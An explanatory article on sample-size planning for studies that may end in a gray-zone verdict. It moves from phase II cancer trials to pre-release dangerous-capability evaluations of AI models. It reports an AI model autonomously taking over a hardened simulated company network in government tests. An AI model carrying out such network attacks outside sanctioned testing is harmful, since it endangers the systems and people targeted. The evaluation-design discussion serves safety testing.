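# Sample-size planning for AI safety evaluations that may end without a clear verdict

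## Error rates, sample size and the gray zone

Sample-size planning means deciding, before collecting any data, how many observations a study needs. If researchers collect too few, chance can obscure what they want to measure, and if they collect too many, they waste money and, in medicine, put more people at risk than the question requires. Most planning methods are for studies with two possible verdicts. Statisticians who work on cancer trials have also developed designs with a third outcome, for results too close to call, and planners can limit in advance how often that outcome occurs. Companies and government institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities before release now face a similar problem. They have to act on the result, but they may not be able to afford a study large enough to produce a clear one.

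### What a phase II trial decides

A new drug normally passes through three phases of testing in people before approval. According to *Step 3*, a public guide from the FDA, the US drug regulator, phase 1 takes 20 to 100 people and looks for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 to test whether the drug benefits a specific population. The FDA says phase 2 studies "aren't large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial". They help the drug's sponsor decide whether to run a phase 3 trial, and about a third of drugs get through phase 2.

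The sponsor can get this decision wrong in two ways. Dropping a drug that works could deprive future patients of a valuable treatment, as *A Review of Perspectives on the Use of Randomization* (Grayling, Dimairo and colleagues, 2019) points out, and continuing with a useless one could waste the substantial resources that a phase III trial uses.

Phase II trials stay small despite those stakes. Shan (2025), in *A Time-to-Event Three-Outcome Design for Randomized Phase II Cancer Trials*, says this is because money is short at this stage and patients who receive an experimental drug may get side effects and no benefit. Grayling and colleagues reanalyzed data on 557 phase II cancer trials that three leading journals published between 2010 and 2015. The median number of patients analyzed was 43 in trials where every patient received the new treatment. It was 131 in trials where researchers randomly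 assigned patients to the new treatment or a comparison group and then tested the difference.

Very small trials can screen out treatments that rarely work. In 1961 the statistician Edmund Gehan proposed giving a new cancer drug to 14 patients and dropping it if no tumor responded. If the true response rate were 20%, there would be no responses in 14 patients only about 4% of the time (0.8^14), so that result is decent evidence that the rate is lower. A single response would not settle whether the drug was useful, and Gehan's plan then called for more patients.

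### Two ways to be wrong

Statisticians define the two wrong decisions using a pair of hypotheses. The null hypothesis is the claim that the study has to produce evidence against, typically that a drug is no better than existing treatment. The alternative hypothesis is that there is a specific improvement, large enough to justify continuing. Rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true is a type I error, and its probability is called α. Failing to reject it when the alternative is true is a type II error, with probability β. Power is 1 − β, the chance that the study detects the effect if it exists.

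Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), in *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, give the example of a pilot trial, a small preliminary study that helps researchers judge whether a full trial is feasible. Fifteen people receive a treatment, and the researchers count how many adhere to it. The full trial should go ahead if the true adherence rate is 70% (the alternative hypothesis), but not if it is only 50% (the null hypothesis). The rule is to go ahead if at least 9 of the 15 adhere. This is a two-outcome design because it has one threshold, so every possible result leads to either "go" or "stop".

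The error rates follow from treating each participant as a coin toss. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 15 tosses about 30% of the time, so α is 30%. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives eight or fewer about 13% of the time, so β is 13%. (Wilson and colleagues print 28% for both, which does not match the binomial distribution they use. A type II error of 28% belongs to a threshold of ten.)

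A 30% chance of launching a doomed trial is high. The obvious remedy is to demand more adherers before going ahead.

| Rule for going ahead | Type I error (true rate 50%) | Type II error (true rate 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more of 15 | 30% | 13% |
| 10 or more of 15 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 or more of 15 | 6% | 48% |

Each step up the scale roughly halves the first error rate and doubles the second. With 15 people, no threshold gets both below 25%. If the decision requires lower error rates, the trial is underpowered, and only adding participants will reduce both. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the pilot would need 53 participants to hold α to 5% and β to 10%.

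Figures like 5% and 10% come largely from habit. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists 5% or 1% as conventional for α and 20% or 10% for β. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (2020) describes the 5% level as arbitrary and recommends choosing it by the consequences of the error. In phase II, an α of 10% or more can be reasonable, because a later trial will check any positive result before doctors change what they prescribe. In the data of Grayling and colleagues, however, the median type I error rate was still 5%, both in trials without a comparison group and in randomized comparisons. The median type II error rate was higher, at 14% in trials without a comparison group and 20% in randomized ones, so a typical randomized phase II trial accepted a one-in-five chance of missing a drug as good as its planners hoped for.

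Planners have to do this arithmetic before the study. Researchers with a disappointing result sometimes calculate power afterwards, using the effect they observed. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (2025) warns that this figure can mislead and adds almost nothing, since it only restates the result.

### Why small differences need large samples

The gap between 50% and 70% is wide, and narrower gaps cost far more. For a comparison of the averages of two equal groups, Hickey and colleagues give a standard approximate formula for the number of people n in each group:

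n = 2σ² (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much individuals vary, and μ₁ − μ₂ is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The two z values come from the normal distribution and grow as the planner sets lower error rates. They are 1.96 for an α of 5% split between the two directions and 0.84 for 80% power.

The difference appears squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the required sample. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so researchers need four times as many people to halve that error and detect a difference half as large.

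Hickey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a fictitious trial of watermelon extract for high blood pressure. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, detecting a drop of 7 mmHg with 80% power takes 33 people per group, and detecting a drop of 3.5 mmHg takes 129. Proportions behave similarly. With α at 5% and β at 10% as before, the adherence pilot would need roughly 210 participants to tell 50% from 60%, compared with 53 to tell 50% from 70%. Tightening the error rates has a smaller effect. Raising power from 80% to 90% in the blood-pressure trial adds about a third to the sample. So the difference to detect usually affects sample size more than the error rates do.

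When researchers cannot reach the required sample size, they can calculate the power that the largest feasible sample would give. If that power is too low, Hickey and colleagues suggest using the result to argue for more funding, choosing an outcome that occurs more often, pooling patients with other centers, or studying a more uniform group to reduce σ. Some methodologists also defend running the underpowered study anyway, arguing that someone can later combine it with other small studies. That may benefit the literature, but it is less useful to someone who must make a decision next month based on this study alone.

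### A second threshold

Another response is to stop forcing a verdict out of every result. A three-outcome design has two thresholds. A result beyond either one leads to a firm verdict, as before. The range between them is the gray zone, where the rule prescribes no decision. Applied to the pilot with 15 participants, the design could look like this:

| 0 to 8 adherers | 9 or 10 adherers | 11 to 15 adherers |
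|---|---|---|
| Stop | Gray zone: no decision yet | Go |

If the true rate is 50%, a wrong "go" now requires at least 11 adherers, which has a 6% probability. If the true rate is 70%, a wrong "stop" requires eight or fewer, which has a 13% probability. With 15 people, no single threshold gets both error rates this low. These immediate error rates count only wrong firm verdicts and exclude whatever happens after a gray one.

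Compared with the rule of nine or more, the gray zone holds up many wrong decisions to go ahead, but also many right ones. The pilot ends in the gray zone 24% of the time if the true rate is 50%, and 35% of the time if it is 70%. At a true rate of 70%, the chance of an immediate and correct "go" drops from 87% to 52%.

Researchers who run pilot trials already use rules of this shape, called traffic-light criteria, with amber between red and green. Wilson and colleagues found three motives for them in the literature. A gray zone may reduce wrong decisions due to chance. It lets researchers consider other evidence and the views of other stakeholders when the main result is borderline. It also lets them fix a problem, such as a poor follow-up procedure, and then go ahead. Daniel Sargent and colleagues, who proposed a three-outcome design for phase II cancer trials in 2001, also thought such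 a design was closer to actual practice. Under a single threshold, a borderline result technically settles the decision, but the people in charge may overrule it in light of other information.

Shan favors the design because a small trial can leave its sponsor unsure what to do next whether or not the protocol provides for that, and a planner who has to write down the probability of a gray verdict will at least think about it beforehand. The design may also require less data. In one of Shan's examples, a randomized cancer trial with both error rates at 15% has to continue until 93 patients have died or seen their disease progress. If the planner accepts a gray verdict about 10% of the time under either hypothesis, the trial needs only 64 such patients.

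### Testing an AI model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it. Developers run these tests themselves, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also works with companies to run them. The tests discussed here measure whether a model is capable of, for instance, helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network.

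Many developers compare evaluation results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it reviewed for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability for its forthcoming model Astra. After more testing, it announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold.

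Most capability thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has one for systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Evaluators have to translate that description into a number, such as a success rate on a specified task, before they can calculate a sample size. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

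This sort of planning suits two kinds of evaluation, and RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both. In a human trial, or uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without access to an AI model and compare the two groups' performance. This closely resembles a randomized phase II trial, and researchers likewise have to recruit and pay for every participant. An automated benchmark is a set of test items that a model answers and a computer scores. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, counts both multiple-choice and open-ended questions as automated benchmarks. The sample in a benchmark consists of items, which may be much cheaper than people but are not independent the way patients in a trial are.

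Both kinds of evaluation can go wrong in the same two ways as a drug trial. A false clearance judges a model to be below a danger threshold when it is above it, and a false alarm judges it to be above when it is below. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says capability assessments need enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects, but a team with 40 volunteers and a release date may be unable to achieve that. The team could set one decision threshold and accept the error rates, or set two and accept that the evaluation might be inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, someone still has to decide whether to release the model or hold it back, and that decision can also be wrong. When an evaluation is too small for a firm verdict, is it better to allow this third outcome, and what is the benefit of doing so?

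## Choosing the hypotheses and deciding which error matters more

Before setting the one or two thresholds that separate acceptable models from dangerous ones, the planner has to choose the quantity that the evaluation measures, a value of it that would be acceptable, and a value that would be dangerous. The planner also has to choose whether "acceptable" or "dangerous" is the null hypothesis. That choice determines which mistake the conventional 5% limit applies to.

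Evaluators can easily leave the quantity they are testing vague. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers prompt it, score its answers and sample the prompts, and on what kind of attacker they have in mind. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older model for which Anthropic's documentation reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful responses matters more for a release decision, because users receive responses, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

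For uplift trials, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio U, the performance of people who have the model divided by that of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. A U of 1 means the model adds nothing. U is infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made an impossible task possible. In a small trial, an infinite U may be due to luck. If 5% of people can do the task without the model, a comparison group of 20 will contain no successes 36% of the time.

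The acceptable and dangerous values need to be some distance apart, because a narrow gap requires a very large sample. The planned error rates hold only at those two values and beyond them. If the true value lies between them, either verdict is possible, and the planner has implicitly accepted both. So the dangerous value should come from an analysis of what attackers could do with the model. If a team raises it from U = 3 to U = 5 because it has only 40 volunteers, it has decided that it can tolerate missing a fourfold uplift.

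### Which claim needs evidence

In a rule-out evaluation the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, so the developer needs evidence of safety. In a rule-in evaluation the null hypothesis is that the model is not dangerous, so someone needs evidence of danger. A type I error therefore means judging a dangerous model safe in a rule-out evaluation, but judging a safe model dangerous in a rule-in evaluation.

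| Study | Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II trial | The drug is no better than existing treatment | Advancing a useless drug | Dropping a useful drug |
| Rule-out evaluation | The model is dangerous | False clearance | False alarm |
| Rule-in evaluation | The model is not dangerous | False alarm | False clearance |

AI safety papers differ on whether the null hypothesis describes the unsafe case or the safe one. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up a certification test whose null hypothesis is that a language model's failure rate is at or above a chosen tolerance. A type I error then certifies an unsafe model, and a type II error fails to certify a safe one. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) reverses the hypotheses in its test for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The null is that the changes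 are legitimate, and the alternative is that they have compromised the model's safety. A 5% limit on type I errors would therefore limit how often the certification test passes unsafe models, but in the fine-tuning test it would limit only false alarms.

The numbers from the adherence pilot show how much the direction of the test matters. Suppose a model makes 15 independent attempts at a hacking task, and a success rate of 50% would be acceptable but 70% would be dangerous. A rule-in evaluation with a type I error of about 5% classifies the model as dangerous if it succeeds at least 11 times. This wrongly flags an acceptable model 6% of the time and misses a dangerous one 48% of the time. A rule-out evaluation with the same type I error limit classifies the model as safe if it succeeds at most seven times. This wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time but fails to clear an acceptable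 one 50% of the time.

If the model succeeds 8, 9 or 10 times, the rule-in evaluation has not shown that it is dangerous, and the rule-out evaluation has not shown that it is safe. With a single threshold, the choice of null hypothesis then decides whether the model is released. A team using the rule-in evaluation would release it, while a team using the rule-out evaluation would hold it back on the same data. A three-outcome design uses both thresholds and treats this range as a gray zone. The result falls in the gray zone about 44% of the time if the model's true success rate is 50%, and 43% of the time if it is 70%.

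### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Most uplift trials test for a difference between two groups, which makes them rule-in evaluations. Suppose 5% of people can complete a dangerous task without a model and 25% can complete it with one, so U is 5. A trial with 20 people in each group would detect this difference only about 38% of the time, using Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) at a one-sided 5% level. In the other 62% of trials, the researchers would report no significant difference, although the model had made people five times as likely to succeed. They would report this even more often with fewer volunteers, so the easiest way to get a reassuring result is to run a very small trial.

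Medicine has faced the same problem. According to Kaur, drug regulators at first took the absence of harmful reactions in small trials as evidence of safety, and began requiring adequately powered trials after failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing when a result is not significant. Researchers set limits in advance for how large an effect could be without mattering, then test whether the data exclude effects beyond those limits. For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit matters, so the test becomes a rule-out evaluation. A small trial will usually fail this test because its data are compatible with both no uplift and a large uplift.

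Some developers already reason this way. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stronger protections because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological or similar weapons, though it had not shown that the model would do so. When OpenAI was still unsure about Astra, it similarly expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls to match the capability the model might have.

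### Whether anyone will check the verdict

Phase II planners often accept a type I error of 10 to 20%, relying on the phase III trial that follows to detect useless drugs. If a useless drug has a 15% chance of passing phase II and a 5% chance of passing phase III, its chance of passing both is below 1%. Dropping a good drug is harder to correct, since a sponsor has little reason to run a phase III trial of a drug that failed phase II. This suggests holding the type II error below the type I error. The typical trials that Grayling and colleagues reanalyzed did the reverse.

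Phase II trials can tolerate more false positives because a phase III trial follows and can catch them. No such trial follows a rule-out evaluation before release, so the same reasoning doesn't justify tolerating false clearances. If the evaluation clears 15% of the dangerous models it tests, the developer releases those models. Monitoring may later expose the mistake, but by then people have already used the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict it, but a company that has published it for download cannot get it back.

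False alarms are easier to correct than missed hazards. A developer that receives a false alarm can delay the release or add safeguards while testers run more tests, which may dispel the concern.

A cheap early benchmark can have phase II tolerance for false flags if a full uplift trial will check the models it flags. But if the models it clears skip the trial, nobody will discover a false clearance before release. The planner should be strictest about whichever error ends the testing, which in this case is a false clearance.

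### The proposal for 95% power

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift researchers should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because missing a model that takes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. Planners should choose the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, for example U ≥ 5, and recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it with α at 5%. Many journals ask for this much power in Registered Reports, which they review before the researchers collect data.

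The proposal also covers trials that measure many outcomes. In such trials, researchers normally correct for the number of tests by making each one stricter, so that they don't mistake chance differences for real effects. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report both the corrected and uncorrected results.

All this is expensive. Raising power from 80% to 95% adds about two-thirds to the sample, according to the formula for comparing two averages. In the example with success rates of 5% and 25%, the team would need roughly 75 people per group instead of 20. Time may be even scarcer than money. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that large human trials can take months while frontier models advance week to week, and that repeating the trials too often could stall the whole process.

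Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression to the results for older models and using it to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would run new human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This could avoid many trials, but the regression needs good trials of older models, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that existing ones are too small. Its predictions would also be least reliable for a model much more capable than its predecessors, which is when an evaluation matters most.

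They say that one error is worse than the other, yet they set both error rates at 5%. A planner could instead accept more false alarms, which would reduce the number of people needed. In a one-sided test, a trial with a 20% false alarm rate and a 5% false clearance rate needs about as many people as one with those rates reversed, because the two z values in the formula swap places. A team that can recruit only enough people for the conventional 80% power could therefore have 95% power with the same number, but it would have to delay or restrict one in five acceptable models.

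### Deriving the threshold from costs

Whether that is a good trade depends on what each error costs and on how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place. Kaur combines the two into a threshold for the evidence. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost if

P(dangerous | data) × L ≤ P(acceptable | data)

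Dividing both sides by L and by the probability on the right gives the same condition in terms of odds: the odds that the model is dangerous, after seeing the data, must be no more than 1/L. These odds are the prior odds O₀, which the team held before the evaluation, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. The condition for release is therefore O₀ × Λ ≤ 1/L, or

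Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L × O₀)

Kaur gives the example of a regulator that considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. Then τ is 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01, so the result has to be at least 100 times as probable for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 1% of independent test prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, and the tested model produces no harmful responses. Each harmless response multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so the regulator needs 915 of them to reach 0.01. If both harm rates were ten times lower, it would need 9,204, and for the rarest harms it would need more than any feasible benchmark could supply.

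The regulator needs only a rough value for L, because the required number of clean responses grows with the logarithm of L. Treating an unsafe release as 10,000 times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, only doubles the requirement to 1,829.

If both error rates in a trial are 5%, a dangerous model passes with probability 0.05 and an acceptable one with probability 0.95, so a pass multiplies the odds of danger by a likelihood ratio of about 0.053. If those odds were even before the trial, a pass meets the same threshold for release only if L is 19 or less. With L at 100, the probability of danger before the trial must be no more than about 16%. A pass in the rule-in evaluation with 15 attempts is much weaker evidence. Dangerous models pass it 48% of the time and acceptable ones 94% of the time, so a pass only about halves the odds of danger.

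Prior odds are a judgment, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to set them low. Kaur asks developers to publish L and O₀ with the result, which at least lets outsiders dispute them. The formula also covers only release and delay. A developer that can release with safeguards, or that has a default action for gray verdicts, has more possible losses to compare.

### Ruling a capability in with a few runs

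Showing that a model is dangerous can take far less data than showing that it is safe, if the question is whether the model can do a task at all. One genuine success refutes the null hypothesis that it cannot.

A recent example comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest of the institute's simulated company networks, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

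One successful run would have shown that the attack was possible. Repeating the run guards against a fluke or a scoring mistake and measures how reliably the attack works. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 give 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions is above about 78%.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that those conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial internal access than intended. The runs therefore show that the models can take over a hardened network from a partial foothold, but not that they can break in from outside or avoid detection. The institute still concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and executing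 a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

Twelve failures would be much weaker evidence in the other direction. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs will fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time, yet an attacker who can pay for 30 runs with that model has a 96% chance of at least one success. This worry is realistic because capable models do fail often. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Three of those ten attempts, chosen at random, would all be failures 29% of the time.

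More runs would narrow that uncertainty, but only for the setup the testers used. According to Thesis9, the institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompting. Failures are weak evidence unless testers know how often their procedure brings out the capability in a model that has it. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model already known to be capable. If a procedure succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, three independent failures are enough to reach a τ of 0.01. The Astra runs are a partial check because they show that a model could solve the network with the institute's tools, but they don't show how often the same setup would succeed with a model only just capable of the attack.

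## Calculating the sample size of a trial with three outcomes

The sample size of a two-outcome design follows from a formula once the planner has chosen two hypotheses and two error rates. For a three-outcome design, the planner must also specify how often the trial has to reach a correct firm verdict. Otherwise, a trial with one patient and a rule that every result is inconclusive would be acceptable, because it would never reach a wrong firm verdict. The designs that statisticians have published since 1992 differ mainly in how they set this requirement.

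### Designs for one group of patients

The biostatistician Barry Storer published a three-outcome design in 1992 for trials that give every patient the new treatment and count how many respond. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the planner limits the probability of missing the correct firm verdict under each hypothesis, counting a gray verdict as a miss. The planner also limits the probability of error when the true response rate is halfway between the hypotheses, where either firm verdict counts as an error. If the hypotheses are response rates of 50% and 70%, a drug with a true rate of 60% is neither clearly useless nor clearly good, so the design encourages a gray verdict.

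In *Notes on Hypothesis Testing under a Single-Stage Design in Phase II Trial*, Lui (2010) states Storer's first two limits differently, as limits only on wrong firm verdicts. The one-patient trial would satisfy Lui's limits, so they could not determine a sample size.

Sargent, Chan and Goldberg (2001), in *A three-outcome design for phase II clinical trials*, also allowed for borderline results, but they limited the gray zone instead of encouraging it. The planner sets limits on the immediate error rates, α_a and β_a. The planner also limits the probability of a gray verdict, which is λ if the null hypothesis is true and δ if the alternative is, and then searches for the smallest sample for which some pair of thresholds meets all four limits. The design does not address true values between the hypotheses.

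Wilson and colleagues calculate that the adherence pilot would need 42 participants under a Sargent design with immediate error rates of 5% and 10%, if the planner accepts up to a 10% chance of a gray verdict under each hypothesis. A two-outcome design would need 53 participants.

But a gray zone does not always reduce the sample size. In *Beyond p-values*, Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander (2019) work out a Sargent design for a lung cancer drug, with a response rate of 7.5% as the null hypothesis and 27.5% as the alternative. They allow 5% wrong "go" verdicts and 10% wrong "stop" verdicts, and require at least 80% correct stops and 90% correct goes. These requirements take 27 patients. The trial stops the drug if three or fewer patients respond and advances it if five or more do, so four responses fall in the gray zone.

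| True response rate | Stop (0–3) | Gray (4) | Go (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 12.5% | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| 17.5% | 28% | 20% | 52% |
| 22.5% | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| 27.5% | 4% | 6% | 90% |

A two-outcome design with the same 27 patients and a single threshold at five responders would already meet the limits, with error rates of 4.8% and 9.9%. Adding the gray zone only moves trials with four responders from "stop" to gray, which lowers wrong stops from 10% to 4% and correct stops from 95% to 86%. The gray zone did not reduce the sample size because requiring 90% correct goes left no room for gray verdicts beyond the 10% already allowed for wrong stops. The adherence pilot needed fewer patients because it required a correct "go" only 80% of the time.

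### Adding a comparison group

These designs compare the new treatment with a fixed rate from past patients. In 2007 Hong and Wang extended Sargent's approach to randomized trials with a second group. According to Rubinstein (2014), in *Phase II design*, randomized trials need up to four times as many patients as single-group trials for similar error rates. The difference between two measured rates has about twice the variance of one rate, so each of the two groups has to be about twice as large as the group in a single-group trial.

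*Three-Outcome Dual-Criterion Randomized Phase II Clinical Trial Design* (Wang, Chi and Lin, 2025) tested Hong and Wang's method on 20 pairs of response rates. With both error rates limited to 20%, the method reduced the sample size by at most 22.7% compared with a conventional design, and in four of the 20 pairs it reduced it little or not at all. With error rates of 10%, the largest reduction was 34.0%.

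### Shan's design for time-to-event data

Shan applied the same kind of limits to randomized trials that measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Some newer drugs slow tumor growth without shrinking tumors, so counting tumor responses can miss their benefit. Shan cites a phase III trial in which the liver cancer drug sorafenib produced a response in only 2% of patients but still meaningfully extended survival.

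Researchers usually summarize such trials with a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet progressed or died do so at a given moment. The hazard ratio is the hazard with the new drug divided by the hazard without it. A ratio of 1 means the drug has no effect, and 0.65 means patients on the drug progress or die at 65% of the rate without it. Shan assumes the ratio stays the same throughout the trial.

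The calculation uses the logarithm of the hazard ratio, θ, which is zero for a useless drug and negative for a helpful one. In Shan's main example the null hypothesis is θ₀ = log 1 = 0 and the alternative is θ₁ = log 0.65 = −0.431. (Shan prints the condition 0 < θ₁ < θ₀, which this example violates. The method only needs θ₁ < θ₀.)

**The estimate.** Each time a patient progresses or dies, the log-rank test compares two numbers: 1 or 0, according to whether that patient was taking the new drug, and the share of patients still at risk who were taking it. If the drug works, its patients turn up among the events less often than their share. Summing these differences over all d events, and rescaling the total, gives an estimate θ̂ that approximately follows a normal distribution:

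θ̂ ~ N(θ, (1 + r)² / (r d))

Here r is the number of patients who get the new drug for each patient who does not. With equal groups r is 1, and the standard error, the typical random error in θ̂, is 2/√d. Precision therefore depends on the number of events, and a trial needs many more patients than events. Roychoudhury and colleagues describe a randomized lung cancer trial whose team expected to enroll about 200 patients to observe 70 events.

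**The four constraints.** The trial ends in "go" if θ̂ falls below a boundary G and in "stop" if it falls above a higher boundary S. Between them is the gray zone. The planner requires that

- P(go) ≤ α_a if θ = θ₀
- P(stop) ≤ β_a if θ = θ₁
- P(stop) ≥ c₀ if θ = θ₀
- P(go) ≥ c₁ if θ = θ₁

The last two set a minimum for correct firm verdicts. They also limit the gray zone, because the probability of a gray result under each hypothesis is what remains after subtracting the probabilities of a wrong and a correct firm verdict: λ = 1 − α_a − c₀ and δ = 1 − β_a − c₁. (In Shan's notation, c₀ and c₁ are η and π.)

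**Two event counts.** Let z(x) be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability x. The "go" boundary has to be far enough below θ₀ that a useless drug rarely crosses it, and far enough above θ₁ that a good drug usually does:

G = θ₀ − z(1 − α_a) × SE

G = θ₁ + z(c₁) × SE

Both can hold only if the standard error SE is small enough. Setting the two expressions equal and substituting (1 + r)/√(r d) for SE gives the number of events that the "go" boundary needs:

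d_G = (1 + r)² [z(1 − α_a) + z(c₁)]² / [r (θ₀ − θ₁)²]

The same steps for the "stop" boundary, S = θ₁ + z(1 − β_a) × SE = θ₀ − z(c₀) × SE, give

d_S = (1 + r)² [z(1 − β_a) + z(c₀)]² / [r (θ₀ − θ₁)²]

The paper prints each of these two formulas under the other's equation, but Shan's R code uses them correctly. Each is the formula for an ordinary two-outcome test. The first is for a test of the null hypothesis, with type I error α_a and power c₁. The second is for a test of the alternative, with type I error β_a and power c₀. A three-outcome design applies both tests to the same data, and the verdict is gray if neither test rejects its hypothesis.

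**The main example.** Shan sets both immediate error rates to 15% and both minimums for correct firm verdicts to 75%, which leaves about 10% for gray verdicts under each hypothesis. The z values are 1.036 and 0.674. With equal groups, both counts come to 4 × (1.036 + 0.674)² / 0.431² = 63.1, which rounds up to 64 events. The standard error is then 2/√64 = 0.25. The "go" boundary lies 1.036 standard errors below zero, at −0.259, and the "stop" boundary lies 0.674 standard errors below zero, at −0.169. Converted back to hazard ratios, the rule is:

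| Estimated hazard ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 0.772 | Go |
| 0.772 to 0.845 | Gray zone |
| Above 0.845 | Stop |

A two-outcome design with 15% errors needs 93 events because its power has to be 85% instead of 75%. With 75% power, it would need 64, the same as the three-outcome design. The three-outcome trial rejects 15% of good drugs and leaves another 10% undecided in the gray zone, so 25% miss the "go" boundary. Whether this design is a real saving depends on what happens to the undecided drugs.

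The two counts match in this example only because the limits are symmetrical. If the planner makes the "go" boundary stricter, with α_a at 5% and c₁ at 80%, and keeps the other two limits the same, d_G is 134 and d_S is still 64. The trial needs the larger number of events, which is more than the "stop" boundary requires. Shan uses the surplus to lower β_a from 15% to about 3.5%. If d_S were the larger count, Shan would raise c₁. Both choices make the trial less likely to discard a good drug. With 134 events, the planner could instead keep β_a at 15% and raise from 75% to 93% the share of useless drugs that the trial correctly stops.

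Shan's table of designs shows how the sample size depends on the planner's choices. The last column below applies the same formula without a gray zone.

| Hazard ratio to detect | Immediate error rates | Correct firm verdicts | Gray verdicts | Events | Events with two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15% | 75% | 10% | 25 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 98 | 142 |
| 0.65 | 15% | 75% | 10% | 64 | 93 |
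| 0.65 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 53 | 93 |
| 0.65 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 41 | 62 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 70% | 5% | 31 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 150 | 228 |

The size of the effect to detect has the most influence on the sample size, as in two-outcome designs. Planning to detect a hazard ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.65 raises the required count from 41 to 150. The gray zone reduces the sample size by the same percentage whatever the hazard ratio. The reduction is about 31% when the planner accepts 15% errors and 10% gray verdicts, and 43% with 15% gray verdicts.

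### When the truth lies in the middle

Shan's 64-event design usually doesn't give a gray verdict, even when the drug is truly borderline. A hazard ratio of about 0.81 (θ = −0.214) lies midway between the two boundaries. Each boundary is 0.045 away on the log scale, or 0.18 standard errors, and a normal variable falls that close to its mean only 14% of the time.

| True hazard ratio | Stop | Gray | Go |
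|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.81 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| 0.65 | 15% | 10% | 75% |

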